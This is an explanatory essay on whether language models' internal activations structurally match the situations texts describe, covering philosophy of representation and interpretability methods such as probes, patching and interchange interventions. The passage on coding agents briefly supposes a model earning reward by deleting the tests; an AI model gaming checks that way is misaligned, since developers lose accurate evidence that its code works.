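# Structural correspondence between language models' internal representations and the situations they describe

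## What does it mean for a model to share the structure of a situation?

A language model is a computer program that learns, from a very large body of text, to predict which piece of text comes next. As it runs, it turns its input into long lists of numbers, which researchers can copy out and study. Much of what people write describes situations, such as a key lying in a box, so researchers in AI and philosophy have asked whether the numbers inside a language model are organised in the same way as the situation in the text. If so, something in the numbers would correspond to the key, something else to the box, and a relation between the two to the key being in the box. Philosophers call such a match a structural correspondence.

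A short story might read: "Anna is in the kitchen. The key is in the red box, not in the blue box. Anna moves the key." A reader could sketch the scene without using any of the story's words. The sketch would show a woman, two boxes and a key, with the key inside one box and outside the other.

### Small-scale models and situation models

The Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik (1943), in *The Nature of Explanation*, suggested that an organism carries a "small-scale model" of the outside world in its head and tries out actions on it first. Craik used "model" to mean a physical system whose "relation-structure" is similar to that of the process it imitates. One of his examples was Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys and levers that combines oscillations of various frequencies to reproduce the rise and fall of the tide at a given place. Its parts depend on one another in the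 way that the components of a tide do, although the machine looks nothing like the sea.

According to *What are mental models?*, Craik still thought that human reasoning relies on verbal rules. In *Mental models and human reasoning*, the psychologist Philip Johnson-Laird (2010) argued that people reason with mental models, whose structure corresponds as far as possible to the structure of what they represent. Suppose someone learns that object A is left of B and that B is left of C. D stands in front of A, E stands in front of C, and the task is to work out where D is relative to E. A reasoner using formal rules must first derive that A is left of C and then apply complicated axioms about two dimensions. A reasoner with a mental layout can see from it that D is left of E. If E is in front of B instead, the formal proof is shorter but the layout is no simpler. Experiments found no reliable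 difference in difficulty between the two problems, which favours the view that people reason with layouts.

Research on reading took a similar turn in 1983. Zwaan and Radvansky (1998) recount in *Situation Models in Language Comprehension and Memory* that, until then, many psychologists thought understanding a text meant building a mental representation of the text itself. Books by Johnson-Laird and by Teun van Dijk and Walter Kintsch shifted attention to what the text is about. In a passage that Gernsbacher quotes, Van Dijk and Kintsch used the term "situation model" for a reader's mental representation of what a text describes, including the people in it, what they do and what happens. Kintsch's theory distinguishes the situation model from two other things a reader may retain, which Graesser and Zwaan describe as the surface code (the exact wording) and the textbase (the explicit propositions,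 without their exact wording).

A 1972 experiment by Bransford, Barclay and Franks, which Zwaan and Radvansky retell, illustrates the difference. Some people heard that three turtles rested *on* a floating log and a fish swam beneath *them*. Later they often believed they had heard that the fish swam beneath *it*. People who heard that the turtles rested *beside* the log rarely made this mistake. The wording changes in the same way in both cases, but only in the first do the two sentences describe the same situation, because a fish beneath turtles on a log is also beneath the log.

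### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words (Millière and Buckner, *The Philosophy of Language Models*, 2026). It replaces each token with a vector (a list of numbers) and revises these vectors through a series of layers. Llama 2-7b, a fairly small open-weight model from Meta, has 32 layers and uses vectors of 4,096 numbers.

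A layer contains two sorts of component. Attention heads move information between tokens: for each token, a head computes how relevant the other tokens are and takes a weighted combination of information from them. The neurons of the layer's MLP (multilayer perceptron) work on one token position at a time. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of the numbers at that position and passes it through a simple non-linear function. Both sorts of component add their results to the vector that was already there:

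x(next layer) = x + (output of the attention heads) + (output of the MLP neurons)

Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Every layer reads from it and adds to it, so it is the natural place to look for structure that matches the situation.

In models that generate text, such as the GPT and Llama families, an attention head can draw only on the current token and earlier ones. In the story about Anna, the vectors at "The key is in the red box" therefore cannot change when the model processes "Anna moves the key". If the model encodes a new position for the key, it must do so at later tokens. A researcher who looks for "the model's state for the key" must therefore choose a token position and a layer, and the result can depend on that choice.

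A vector of 4,096 numbers defines a point in a space with 4,096 axes, called the activation space. Points in this space lie at distances and in directions from one another, and a direction can correspond to a property of the input, which researchers call a feature. To measure a feature, they multiply each number in the vector x by the matching number in a direction w and add the products. The total is high when the property is present and low when it is absent. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, recalls an early example that Mikolov and colleagues found in 2013 in a simpler kind of network. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen".

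A single vector has to carry many features at once. On the hypothesis of superposition, which Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, states in a general form, it does so by addition:

x = φ₁(z₁) + φ₂(z₂) + … + φₘ(zₘ) + η(ξ)

Here z₁ to zₘ are the values of different concepts, such as a colour or a date. Each φ turns a value into a vector, and η(ξ) stands for everything else in the text. A concept that is either present or absent needs only one direction, but one with a continuous range of values can occupy a curve, loop or sheet that bends through several dimensions. Modell calls such a shape a representation manifold.

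### What a situation consists of

The other side of the match also needs a definition. A situation, for this purpose, is a set of things with properties and relations, as a text describes them, which may change as the text goes on. Nothing requires it to be real; Anna does not exist. Situation semantics, a theory of meaning that Jon Barwise and John Perry developed in the early 1980s, supplies a convenient notation. In its simplest form, as the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry *Situations in Natural Language Semantics* sets out, a state of affairs consists of a relation, the individuals that stand in it, and a polarity, yes or no. The second sentence of the story then gives two states of affairs:

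⟨⟨in, key, red box; yes⟩⟩
⟨⟨in, key, blue box; no⟩⟩

Perry (1998), in *Semantics, situation*, explains polarity using pairs of opposite possibilities, such as a person doing something at a certain time or not doing it. The situation at that time and place determines which of the two is factual. A short text cannot settle every such pair, and situation semantics allows for this by working with partial worlds instead of complete ones, so whether something happened can be yes, no or open.

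| Relation and things | Before Anna moves the key | After Anna moves the key |
|---|---|---|
| in, Anna, kitchen | yes | yes, as far as anyone can tell |
| in, key, red box | yes | no, on the likeliest reading |
| in, key, blue box | no | open |
| in, red box, kitchen | open (most readers would assume yes) | open |

The row for the blue box is easy to get wrong. The key was not in the blue box, but Anna may have just put it there.

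### Exact, one-way and graded matches

Williams describes a structural correspondence as a relation-preserving map. Let f be a rule that assigns an internal state f(a) to each thing a. Let R be a relation among the things, such as "in", and S a relation among the states, such as "a score computed from the two vectors passes a threshold". The map f is a structural correspondence if S(f(a), f(b)) holds whenever R(a, b) holds. S need not resemble R. One vector is not inside another the way a key is inside a box, just as no water runs through Kelvin's pulleys. Some mapping is nearly always available, so a bare match is weak evidence of representation. But matches differ in strength, partly in whether R(a, b) also holds whenever S(f(a), f(b)) holds.

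In the strictest case, an isomorphism, f gives each thing its own state, no state is left over, and R(a, b) holds exactly when S(f(a), f(b)) does. Someone who knew f and S could then tell from the states alone whether one thing is in another.

A homomorphism f guarantees that whenever R(a, b) holds, S(f(a), f(b)) holds too, but S may also hold where R does not. Suppose the key is in the red box, and a model uses a single state for both the red box and the blue box. S holds between the key's state and this shared state, so every true statement about what is in what has a counterpart inside the model. But S then also holds for the key and the blue box, even though the key is not in the blue box. Such a model could correctly answer "Is the key in a box?" but would lack the information to answer "Which one?".

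For values such as colours or dates, the distances between them matter as well as their relations. An isometry is a map that preserves all distances, often up to a common scale. Suppose, with invented numbers, that red is 2 units from orange and 6 from blue in some measure of perceived colour, and that orange is 5 from blue. Internal states at distances of 1, 3 and 2.5 would match exactly, at half the scale. Distances of 2, 4.5 and 3 would not match, although the three pairs would still be in the right order and the correlation with the colour distances would be 0.92.

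In practice, researchers mostly find imperfect matches of this sort, which vary in degree. Williams cites a 2021 study in which Abdou and colleagues compared the activations that colour words produce in three early models, BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, with a standard map of perceived colour. The correspondence was modest but statistically significant. A model may have some of the structure even when the correlation is weak. Modell's definition of a manifold, for instance, requires only a continuous map that sends different values to different points. A curve of dates can satisfy it while stretching one decade and squeezing another. Craik expected any working model to break down somewhere, because it differs from the thing it imitates. The useful question is then where it breaks down, and the answer depends on which part of the situation one is considering.

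### Four kinds of structure

The story about Anna contains at least four kinds of structure, and a model that captures one does not necessarily capture the others. Researchers look for each kind with probes, which are small classifiers or regressions that predict a property from a model's activations, and with interventions, which change the activations while the model runs.

Geometry captures order and distance among values more directly than it captures other kinds of structure. If the second box were orange instead of blue, its colour would be closer to that of the red box, and a model that matches the structure of colour would have closer states for the two boxes. Researchers have to check that this closeness comes from the situation and not from the wording. Zwaan and Radvansky point out that when a text describes the objects in a room by going round in a circle, the first and last objects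 may be next to each other in the room but far apart in the text. States that reflect only nearness in the text would put these two objects far apart.

Good geometry of this sort does not by itself encode binding, meaning which property or role belongs to which thing. The story's second sentence and "The key is in the blue box, not in the red box" contain the same words in a different order. If a model simply added up one vector for each word, both sentences would give the same total, φ(red) + φ(blue) + …, and the key's location would be lost even if every colour vector were in exactly the right place. Addition can encode binding only if the vector for "red" differs according to the role that red plays, for example with one version for the box with the key and another for the box without it. *Toward a Unified Mathematics of Concepts* (Shani, 2026) compares ten mathematical frameworks and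 makes the general point that geometric representations naturally support graded similarity, but the geometry alone does not specify how concepts combine.

Conversely, a model could bind the key to the right box without representing how similar the boxes' colors are. It could give the boxes arbitrary labels, like row numbers in a database, and attach the key to the right label. Nothing in the labels would then place the red box nearer to the orange one than to the blue one.

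Both of these concern a single moment. When Anna moves the key, some relations have to change while the rest stay the same. Zwaan and Radvansky describe human readers as building a model of the current clause and then merging it into an integrated model of everything so far, a step they call updating. A language model could have a perfect match after the second sentence and still go wrong when the key moves. It might keep the key in the red box, or it might lose relations that haven't changed, such as Anna's being in the kitchen. AI researchers often use the term "world model" for internal states that match the state of some domain and change as that state changes, so matching a single scene would not be enough to qualify.

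Polarity, whether a statement affirms or denies the fact it describes, differs from the other features because a picture has no obvious way to show it. A drawing of an empty blue box looks the same whether the text denied that the key was there or never mentioned it. Johnson-Laird's mental models, which are otherwise built to resemble what they represent, need a special symbol for negation. To process "not in the blue box", a language model has to relate the key to the blue box and then mark that relation as denied. If it did only the first, it would represent the key as being in both boxes. If it instead used the shortcut "things are in the box mentioned last", it would place the key in the blue box, the only place the story rules out.

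A model also has to update polarity when the situation changes. Once Anna has moved the key, the denial about the blue box no longer holds, and the status of that relation changes from no to open. The sentence "Anna moves the key" doesn't mention the blue box, so a model can get this right only if it also updates facts that are not in the new sentence.

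## When does a structural match count as representing something?

Suppose researchers find three vectors inside a model that match the key and the two boxes in the story about Anna. That match alone may mean very little, for a reason the mathematician Max Newman gave in 1928. Bertrand Russell had held that science reveals only the structure of the physical world. Newman replied that someone who knows only that *some* relation gives the world a certain structure knows hardly more than how many things it contains.

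### Newman's objection with three things

Take the key, the red box and the blue box, and any three internal states, s₁, s₂ and s₃. The states could be vectors from Llama 2 or numbers that somebody picked at random. Pair them off with a map f:

f(key) = s₁, f(red box) = s₂, f(blue box) = s₃

Among these three things, "in" holds only between the key and the red box. If we define a relation S that holds only between s₁ and s₂, then S(f(a), f(b)) holds exactly when a is in b. This makes f an isomorphism, the strictest kind of match.

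If the key were in the blue box, one could define S to hold between s₁ and s₃ instead, and the same states would match that situation just as well. Three things form nine ordered pairs, counting each thing paired with itself, so there are 2⁹ = 512 possible two-place relations among them. One can define S to match any of these relations, as long as the three states are different.

One defence is to allow only relations that researchers can measure, such as distance, and not ones that they write down as a list. This helps, but not enough. Suppose a measurable S holds from s₁ to s₂ and nowhere else. A researcher who pairs s₂ with the red box will conclude that the model has the key in the red box. Another, who pairs s₂ with the blue box and s₃ with the red one, will conclude the opposite, and each has an isomorphism. The states do exclude some situations, such as one with both the key and the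 red box inside the blue box, but they leave open which box the key is in. Something has to fix both the relation and the mapping, and it can't be the researcher's choice. (Very flexible maps between a model's states and a domain bring back the same freedom, which is a problem for measurement.)

### Exploited correspondence

The usual solution is to count a structural match as representation only if the system uses it. Artiga (2026) names Nicholas Shea, Paweł Gładziejewski and Marcin Miłkowski, and Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie among the philosophers who have defended versions of this view. Shea uses the term "exploitation", while O'Brien and Opie use "interpretation", but Williams finds broad agreement on the general form of the condition. In Lee and Calder's summary, which Williams quotes, the system has a task, the outcome depends on a component that structurally resembles the things the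 task involves, and success depends on how close the resemblance is. An exploited correspondence is therefore one that the system's processing depends on and that helps explain why the system succeeds at its task.

Place cells in the hippocampus, a region of the mammalian brain, are the best-known example. Each cell fires most when the animal is in a particular place. Cells for neighbouring places strongly excite one another, so they tend to fire together. Nearness between places thus corresponds to strength of connection between cells. In several models of route planning, the brain can run this network "offline", without the animal moving, to find the shortest way to a goal.

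If those models are right, the example meets Newman's objection. The brain's processing determines which relation among the cells matters, and each cell's link to a place determines the mapping. A rat whose connections matched its surroundings poorly would choose worse routes.

Structuralists also want to distinguish this kind of mechanism from a detector, a state that simply switches on when something is present. A vector that appears whenever a text mentions a box would be a detector. A detector would work the same however its vector related to the vectors for other things, whereas a place cell is useful for planning because of its connections to other cells. Mamak and Milkowski write in *Meaning from matching* that how mechanisms make systematic use of such relations "remains undertheorized". They propose that a system compares several structural matches at once and can detect an error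 when the matches disagree.

### Causal sensitivity and success

Williams divides the question of exploitation into two parts. One, causal sensitivity, is whether the processing depends on the relation among the internal states. Shea gives the colour of neurons as an example of a relation that fails this test. Neurons may differ slightly in hue, and one could map them to buildings in a town so that the redder the neuron, the taller the building. But no process in the brain takes differences in hue as input, so the hues don't represent the heights.

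Showing that changing a vector changes a language model's output is not enough to show that a structural match represents something. Williams notes that Meng and colleagues, who traced the effects of particular activations on factual recall in GPT models in 2022, did not test *relations between* activations. A 2024 study by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick comes closer to doing so. They examined how transformers, chiefly GPT-2 Medium, complete a prompt that gives the capital of France and then asks for the capital of Poland. At certain layers, the model adds a specific vector to the existing one, after which it outputs "Warsaw" instead of "Poland". When the researchers added that same vector in other contexts, the model tended to produce "Beijing" where it would have produced "China".

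The intervention often moved the right city up the model's ranking without changing the answer, and in 37% of cases it had no effect. To treat the experiment as evidence about a relation, Williams also has to speculate a little that the model computes the offset from "France" to "Paris" and applies it to "Poland". If it does, the offset differs from the hue of a neuron because later processing responds to it. Separate experiments would be needed to show whether models respond to distances in general, or to one region of activation space lying inside another.

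The other part of the question is success relevance, which is whether the system does well because its states match this particular domain. Distances between activity patterns in a frog's brain might, by chance, match distances between asteroids in a remote galaxy. Even if the brain were sensitive to the distances between its activity patterns, their match with the asteroids would not explain how the frog catches prey.

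In 2023, Chen and colleagues trained probes to read a city's latitude and longitude from the activations of two small pre-trained models, DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo. They then pushed the activations towards or away from the values that the true coordinates implied. Pushing them away badly damaged the models' ability to identify the city's country, and pushing them closer helped slightly. So the match with geography, or something correlated with it, seems to contribute to the models' answers.

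A model's mistakes can also provide evidence. Millière and Buckner describe a test for cases where a model produces a plural verb after a singular subject. Researchers check whether a probe decodes "plural" from the internal state, shift that state to "singular", and see whether the model then produces a singular verb. If it does, they have some evidence that the state misrepresented the subject and so caused the error. Researchers could run the same test on a model that names the wrong box for Anna's key. The test requires a theory of what the state is supposed to track, because without one the state's value can't count as incorrect.

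### The statistics of words as a rival

People's use of words reflects the things they write about. For example, they use "turquoise" and "navy" in partly similar contexts, and they mention Warsaw in connection with Poland. If a model's states match the statistics of words, and those statistics match the world, then the states will also match the world, even if the model makes no use of their match with the world. Word statistics alone can produce ordered shapes inside a model, so they are a serious rival explanation for a structural match.

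Williams proposes testing the two explanations on cases where they make different predictions. Writers probably mention Australia with Sydney more often than with Canberra, its capital, and Nigeria with Lagos more often than with Abuja, its capital. Researchers could adjust a layer's geometry to fit the true capitals more closely in one run, and to fit the frequencies of word pairs more closely in another. The adjustment that improves performance more would show which correspondence the model exploits. Chen and colleagues adjusted only the match with geography, so their result can't rule out the explanation based on word-pair frequencies.

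The emphasis of Williams's argument has also changed. Williams ends the preprint's abstract with the worry that a system confined to text cannot engage in the right sort of task. In the abstract of the 2026 *Mind & Language* version, on PhilPeople's *Iwan Williams* page, Williams still calls representation of the real world "a live empirical possibility", but now stresses that one must first rule out "more deflationary" accounts of what the states represent.

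Ruling out the rival explanation may be harder than the Sydney example suggests. Its defender can always turn to a richer statistic, such as which city texts *call* the capital. Texts call Canberra the capital far more often than Sydney, and on this statistic the structure of the text matches the structure of the world wherever writers get their facts right. An experiment could then distinguish the two structures only where writers are wrong or out of date.

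### What counts as success?

Williams describes such a case, in which Poland moves its capital to Kraków, hardly anyone hears about it, and nobody retrains the model. When a user asks for Poland's capital, the model still answers "Warsaw". It has failed if its task is to name capitals correctly, but it has succeeded if its task is to predict the most likely next token, because most people still write "Warsaw". We therefore need to define success before we can say which correspondence explains it.

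Williams follows Shea in using a system's history to determine what counts as success. A behaviour may persist because natural selection favoured it, because it helps the individual survive, or because feedback reinforced it. A frog snaps at any small black thing that flies past, but the habit persisted because those things were usually flies, which frogs can eat. Catching a fly therefore counts as a success and catching a windblown seed does not, even if both look the same to the frog.

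In pre-training, the algorithm compares the model's prediction with the token that actually came next and adjusts the weights to make that token more probable, whether or not the text is true. In training on human feedback, reviewers compare pairs of answers, perhaps for how helpful, honest and harmless they are. Their preferences train a second network, the reward model, whose scores guide further training of the language model. Reviewers can prefer one answer because the other is false, so Williams concludes that models trained this way can acquire the task of giving answers that fit the facts.

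The Kraków case also gives some reason to doubt that conclusion. A reviewer who has missed the news will prefer "Warsaw", so the training rewards what reviewers believe to be true. One can answer, as with the frog, that reviewers' beliefs about capitals are mostly right and that this is part of why the training produces useful answers. But this reply is weaker where reviewers are often wrong or cannot check. Ruyant's view in *What do Large Language Models Represent?* fits this worry. He holds that a language model does not directly represent the world but a class of appropriate pieces of language, which its makers construct. He is discussing what the whole model is a model *of*, in the scientific sense of "model", so his view doesn't rule out internal states about capitals.

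The task also doesn't settle what the internal states represent. A model trained only on next-token prediction might have to continue a text by someone who is bad at geography. It could start from the actual capitals and then adjust its output away from them. The model's task is only to predict the text, but a match with the real world helps it do so.

Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) argue in *The Vector Grounding Problem* that next-token training can itself give internal states the function of tracking the world. The same situation can be described in many ways, so a model can often predict text more efficiently by encoding the situation than by storing the descriptions. Training then selects the internal states that encode the situation. They limit this claim to certain domains. Their strongest example is a model trained on records of Othello, a board game with fixed rules in which the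 position determines the legal moves.

Coelho Mollo and Millière agree with Williams that feedback about truth can create tasks that involve the world. They disagree about pre-training. Williams defines the task by what the loss function measures, while Coelho Mollo and Millière also count what a state had to track to keep the loss low. The example of the frog seems to support the broader view, since natural selection rewards offspring, not flies, but Shea's account still makes flies part of the frog's task. However, flies feed the frog regardless of what anyone writes about them, while a capital city affects a pre-trained model's score only through what people have written.

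### The octopus argument

The best-known argument that text is not enough for understanding comes from the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller (2020). In their thought experiment, two English speakers on separate islands send each other messages through an underwater cable, and a highly intelligent octopus taps it. The octopus has never seen a coconut and at first understands no English, but it learns the patterns in the signals well enough to cut the cable and answer in one speaker's place. Bender and Koller hold that the octopus does not understand what it sends, and that the same is true of a language model trained only on text.

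In their version, they predict that the octopus will be unable to help if one of the islanders invents a coconut catapult and asks for advice on building it. Coelho Mollo and Millière remark that language models often give plausible replies to such questions, so they retell the story with an octopus that is never exposed by its replies. This leaves only the intuition that the octopus's messages are meaningless, which needs support from the premise that nothing that learns only from the forms of words can come to represent what the words are about.

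Søgaard (2025) argues in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?* that the premise that language models learn only relations among words is an empirical claim and may be false. Language models are too small to memorise most of their training text, so they must predict missing words some other way. The vectors for English words form a cloud of points similar in shape to the cloud for German words, so researchers can align the two without a dictionary and match "dog" with "Hund". Models of text and models of images also show similar geometries. Søgaard argues that this would be impossible if the models had learned only how words relate to other words in the same language.

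This is a good reply to the charge that the match is trivial. Few alignments will fit thousands of words and a fixed measure of distance, whereas many will fit three states and a relation defined at will. But it is a weaker reply to the octopus argument, because the researchers do the aligning, and the alignment doesn't show that the English model exploits the correspondence. Søgaard grants that aligning one representation with another gives only what he calls weak referential semantics, not a tie to the world itself. Coelho Mollo and Millière would add that linking vectors to more vectors doesn't explain how any of them come to be about coconuts.

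Their own reply is that the octopus is connected to coconuts through the islanders. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can think about it because they learned of it from others. Text carries information about the world to a model through the same sort of chain. Such a chain isn't enough, since every effect carries information about its cause, so they also require that training selected the internal state for carrying that information. This second requirement makes it possible for a state to be wrong. A model can meet it and still sometimes get facts wrong, just as cells in the visual cortex that respond to edges sometimes fire when no edge is there.

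Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, have no firm opinion about the octopus and doubt that the story tells us enough to form one. The octopus clearly carries information about the catapult, but we don't know whether it has internal states whose structure matches the catapult's, whether such states affect its messages, or whether any process selected them. They also point out that the octopus could form hypotheses about whatever produces the signals, as scientists do about things too small to see. In support, they cite a 2024 study by Shai and colleagues, who trained transformers on sequences from artificial processes with hidden states. Although the transformers received only the output symbols, their residual streams encoded how probable each hidden state was, in the geometric arrangement that theory predicts, even when it was a fractal.

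So learning from symbols alone can recover hidden structure. But the experiment can't show what would make a piece of that structure about coconuts rather than something else with the same structure. Goldstein and Levinstein accept that this also depends on conditions other than structure, so the dispute is again about causes and history.

Søgaard thinks that making reference depend on a model's history leads to absurd results. A pre-trained model might already be so good that further training on human feedback leaves every weight unchanged. If only the feedback supplies reference, then the later model refers to things and the earlier one does not, even though the two are identical. Companies often copy language models, so the question of whether identical models can differ in reference would keep coming up. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept a result of this kind. They imagine a model whose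 weights match those of a trained model by chance, and they say that its states represent nothing, because no process has given them a function. Their argument from pre-training makes Søgaard's case less troubling, since the earlier model may already refer to some things. Anyone who thinks that meaning depends only on how a system is organised now will still reject the view that history matters. Interventions cannot settle this part of the dispute, because identical models respond identically to every intervention.

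Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, objects to all theories of grounding because they are made of language, which can produce concepts about grounding but never grounding itself. This objection seems too strong, since we can use a theory of digestion to identify correctly which animals digest food, even though the theory doesn't digest anything.

### Models that act and learn from the results

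Many language models now run programs, edit files and control robots, as well as writing text for people to read. If the octopus lacked a connection to the world, one might expect the ability to act to give these models one.

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that directing a robot is not enough to change what a language model's states represent. Their conclusion covers SayCan, a 2022 system from Google that used a language model to break an instruction into steps for a robot. The robot's success or failure had no effect on the language model's weights, so they conclude that the robot added nothing to what the model's states represent. Williams, by contrast, mentions SayCan as a system whose abilities involve real things. Both judgements can be true if Williams's is about the whole system and theirs is about the language model inside it.

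Later systems such as RT-2 and OpenVLA start from a model trained on text, or on text and images, and train it further to turn images and instructions into robot movements that achieve a goal. Coelho Mollo and Millière do expect new functions in these systems, because the further training favours internal states that carry information about the objects to be handled. If a robot is rewarded only when it brings back Anna's key, an internal state that represents the key as being in the wrong box leads to failure, whatever anyone has written about the key. Word statistics alone would no longer explain the robot's success.

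The same reasoning applies to the coding agents that Goldstein and Levinstein describe, which are language models that write a program, run tests on it and revise it when the tests fail. If developers also train such a model on the outcomes, its success depends on the state of the files rather than on a reviewer's opinion of an answer. But a model that earns a reward whenever the tests pass could earn it by deleting the tests. Its internal states would then have the function of tracking the tests, not whether the program works. Training on files also gives a model's states new functions only to do with files, and doesn't change its states for coconuts.

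## How can the match be measured, and what does each method miss?

Comparing recorded activations with a situation can show that the two match, but not that the model uses the match. Changing activations during a run can also give evidence that the model uses it. Every method leaves researchers some freedom in choosing which states to pair with which things, and where that freedom is large, Newman's objection applies again.

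### Comparing tables of distances

Representational similarity analysis, which AI researchers took over from neuroscience, compares two tables of distances. Suppose a text describes four rooms in a row along a corridor, one unit apart: kitchen, hall, study and bedroom. Four rooms form six pairs, so the corridor supplies six distances. A researcher records one vector per room at a chosen layer and token and computes the six distances between the vectors. With invented numbers for the model:

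| Pair | Distance in the corridor | Distance in the model |
|---|---|---|
| kitchen, hall | 1 | 3 |
| kitchen, study | 2 | 5 |
| kitchen, bedroom | 3 | 4 |
| hall, study | 1 | 4 |
| hall, bedroom | 2 | 5 |
| study, bedroom | 1 | 3 |

The correlation between the two columns is 0.55, where 1 would be perfect. A random assignment would do as well a third of the time, because 8 of the 24 ways to assign the four rooms to the four vectors give a correlation of 0.55 (none gives more). Researchers need to use many more items and report how often shuffled labels match as well as the true ones.

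Representations with good structure can also get middling scores. The invented distances put the four vectors at the corners of a rectangle, and going through the rooms in corridor order traces three of its sides. This path keeps the rooms in the correct order, but it bends, so its two ends lie close together and the correlation drops. A low score may also come from choosing the wrong layer or token.

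A high score shows that the distances among the model's internal states resemble the distances among the things described. A corridor and its mirror image have the same distances, so even a perfect score can't show which end the kitchen is at in the model's representation. The score also doesn't show whether the model uses this structure. *Model Alignment Search*, which proposes a causal way to compare networks, classes this analysis as "correlative". A researcher should also compare the model's distances with distances in the text, because a text that lists the rooms in order could produce the same table.

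### Reading a property with a linear probe

A linear probe predicts a property y from a vector x with d numbers:

ŷ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

The researcher collects vectors for which y is known and chooses the weights w and the constant b to make the squared errors (y − ŷ)² small, usually with a penalty on large weights. The researcher then tests how well the probe predicts y for new examples. For a yes-or-no property, such as whether the key is in the red box, the researcher can set y to 1 or 0 and count any ŷ above some threshold as "yes".

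For Llama 2-7b, the probe's weight vector w contains 4,096 adjustable numbers, so a probe may succeed by memorising its training examples. John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed the control task in 2019 to check for this. They gave each word a random label, the same one wherever the word occurred, and trained the same kind of probe to predict it. The language model could not have learned these random labels in training, so the probe's accuracy on them measures what it can learn by itself. A probe that scores 95% on the real property and 60% on the control is better evidence that the model encodes the property than one that scores 97% and 94%.

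More flexible probes make the problem worse, and a powerful probe may itself supply the structure of the domain. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) note that researchers have proposed several ways to weigh a probe's accuracy against its complexity but have never settled on one.

A probe can also read a property that has no effect on the model's output. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine adding one neuron to a language model. Its value is −1 when the subject of the sentence is masculine and +1 when it is feminine, and it has no outgoing connections. A probe could read the subject's gender perfectly from this neuron, even though the neuron cannot change any output.

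Something similar seems to happen in real models. Modell found that the release dates of songs, films and books became easier to read through the first half of Llama 2-7b's layers, after which readability levelled off. But changing the encoded date at the last token of the title had no effect from layer 20 onwards. By then the model had probably copied the date to later tokens, so the date was still readable at the title but no longer affected the answer.

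A linear probe can miss a property that a network encodes. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, describe small recurrent networks that Csordás and colleagues trained to repeat sequences of symbols. The networks encoded each symbol's identity in the direction of a vector and its position in the vector's order of magnitude. Geiger and colleagues knew of no pretrained large language model that uses a variable encoded non-linearly in this way, but a linear probe is badly suited to finding such an encoding.

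### Patching and steering

Activation patching tests whether an internal state affects a model's output. A researcher runs the model on a base text, "The key is in the red box", and a source text, "The key is in the blue box", and asks each time where the key is. The researcher then reruns the base text, replacing the vector at one layer and token with the vector from the same layer and token in the source run. If the answer changes from "red" to "blue", something in that vector affects the answer. Repeating this across layers and tokens shows where the relevant information is.

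However, the patch transfers every feature that the vector carries. The model might output "blue" because the patch brought in the word "blue", even if the vector doesn't encode where the key is. A useful control is a source text that mentions the blue box but leaves the key in the red one. Patching from that text should not change the answer.

If patching has no effect, the information may still exist at another token, or other parts of the model may make up for the change. Removing a component has the same weakness, because models can sometimes compensate for the loss.

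Steering adds a chosen vector v to the model's current activation vector x, giving x + αv, where α sets the strength. It needs no source text, but it can put the model into states that no text would produce. In *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) report that some of these departures are harmless because later layers ignore them, while others activate pathways that are normally inactive. Successful steering therefore shows that a direction can control the output, but not that it does so in ordinary use. Researchers should compare the effect of v with that of random vectors of the same length and check that the altered states stay close to natural ones.

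### Swapping one variable at a time

An interchange intervention also copies from a source run to a base run, but it can copy only part of a vector:

h′ = h_b + BBᵀ(h_s − h_b)

Here h_b and h_s are the vectors from the base and source runs. The columns of B are k unit vectors at right angles to one another. Bᵀ gives the difference between h_s and h_b along each of these k directions, and B turns those k differences back into a vector. h′ therefore has the source's values along the chosen directions and the base's values along all directions at right angles to them.

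In a two-dimensional example, the base vector is h_b = (1, 4), the source vector is h_s = (5, 2), and the chosen direction is (0.6, 0.8). The difference h_s − h_b is (4, −2), and its component along that direction is 0.8. Adding 0.8 × (0.6, 0.8) to the base gives h′ = (1.48, 4.64). The component of h′ along the chosen direction is 4.6, the same as the source's, and its component at right angles to that direction is −1.6, the same as the base's.

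Distributed Alignment Search (DAS), which Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, learns the directions in B. It needs a hypothesis about the algorithm that the network follows. In one of their tasks, a network receives two pairs of objects and has to say whether the relation within one pair (same or different) also holds within the other. The hypothesised algorithm has two intermediate variables:

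The answer is "yes" if the objects are the same as each other in both pairs, or different from each other in both pairs.

Suppose the base has a matching left pair and a non-matching right pair, and the source has the reverse, so the answer to both is "no". If we copy Q from the source into the base, both variables are then "yes" and the algorithm's answer changes to "yes". A network that implements the algorithm should also change its answer to "yes" when we swap in the source's values along the directions that encode Q. It could not produce "yes" by copying the source's answer, because that answer was "no".

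DAS runs many such swaps and adjusts B by gradient descent until the network's outputs agree with the algorithm's as often as possible. The network's own weights stay fixed. The score on new swaps is the interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA:

IIA = (test swaps where network and algorithm give the same output) ÷ (all test swaps)

This procedure belongs to the theory of causal abstraction. An algorithm passes as a whole only if intervening on any of its variables, alone or in combination, has the same effect as the matching intervention on the network. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement under interventions does not by itself show where the network represents each variable. For that, the theory also requires each variable of the algorithm to have its own separate block of the network's variables, possibly after a change of axes.

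Geiger, Wu and colleagues found a perfect alignment for equality in a small network, but only with rotated axes, since no set of individual neurons aligned perfectly. They found another for lexical entailment, the relation between "dog" and "animal", but those directions broke down into parts that encoded which words were present. A perfect score for a relation can therefore come from a network that stores the two related items and computes the relation later. In Anna's story, directions that pass the test for "the key is in the red box" might likewise represent the key and the red box separately.

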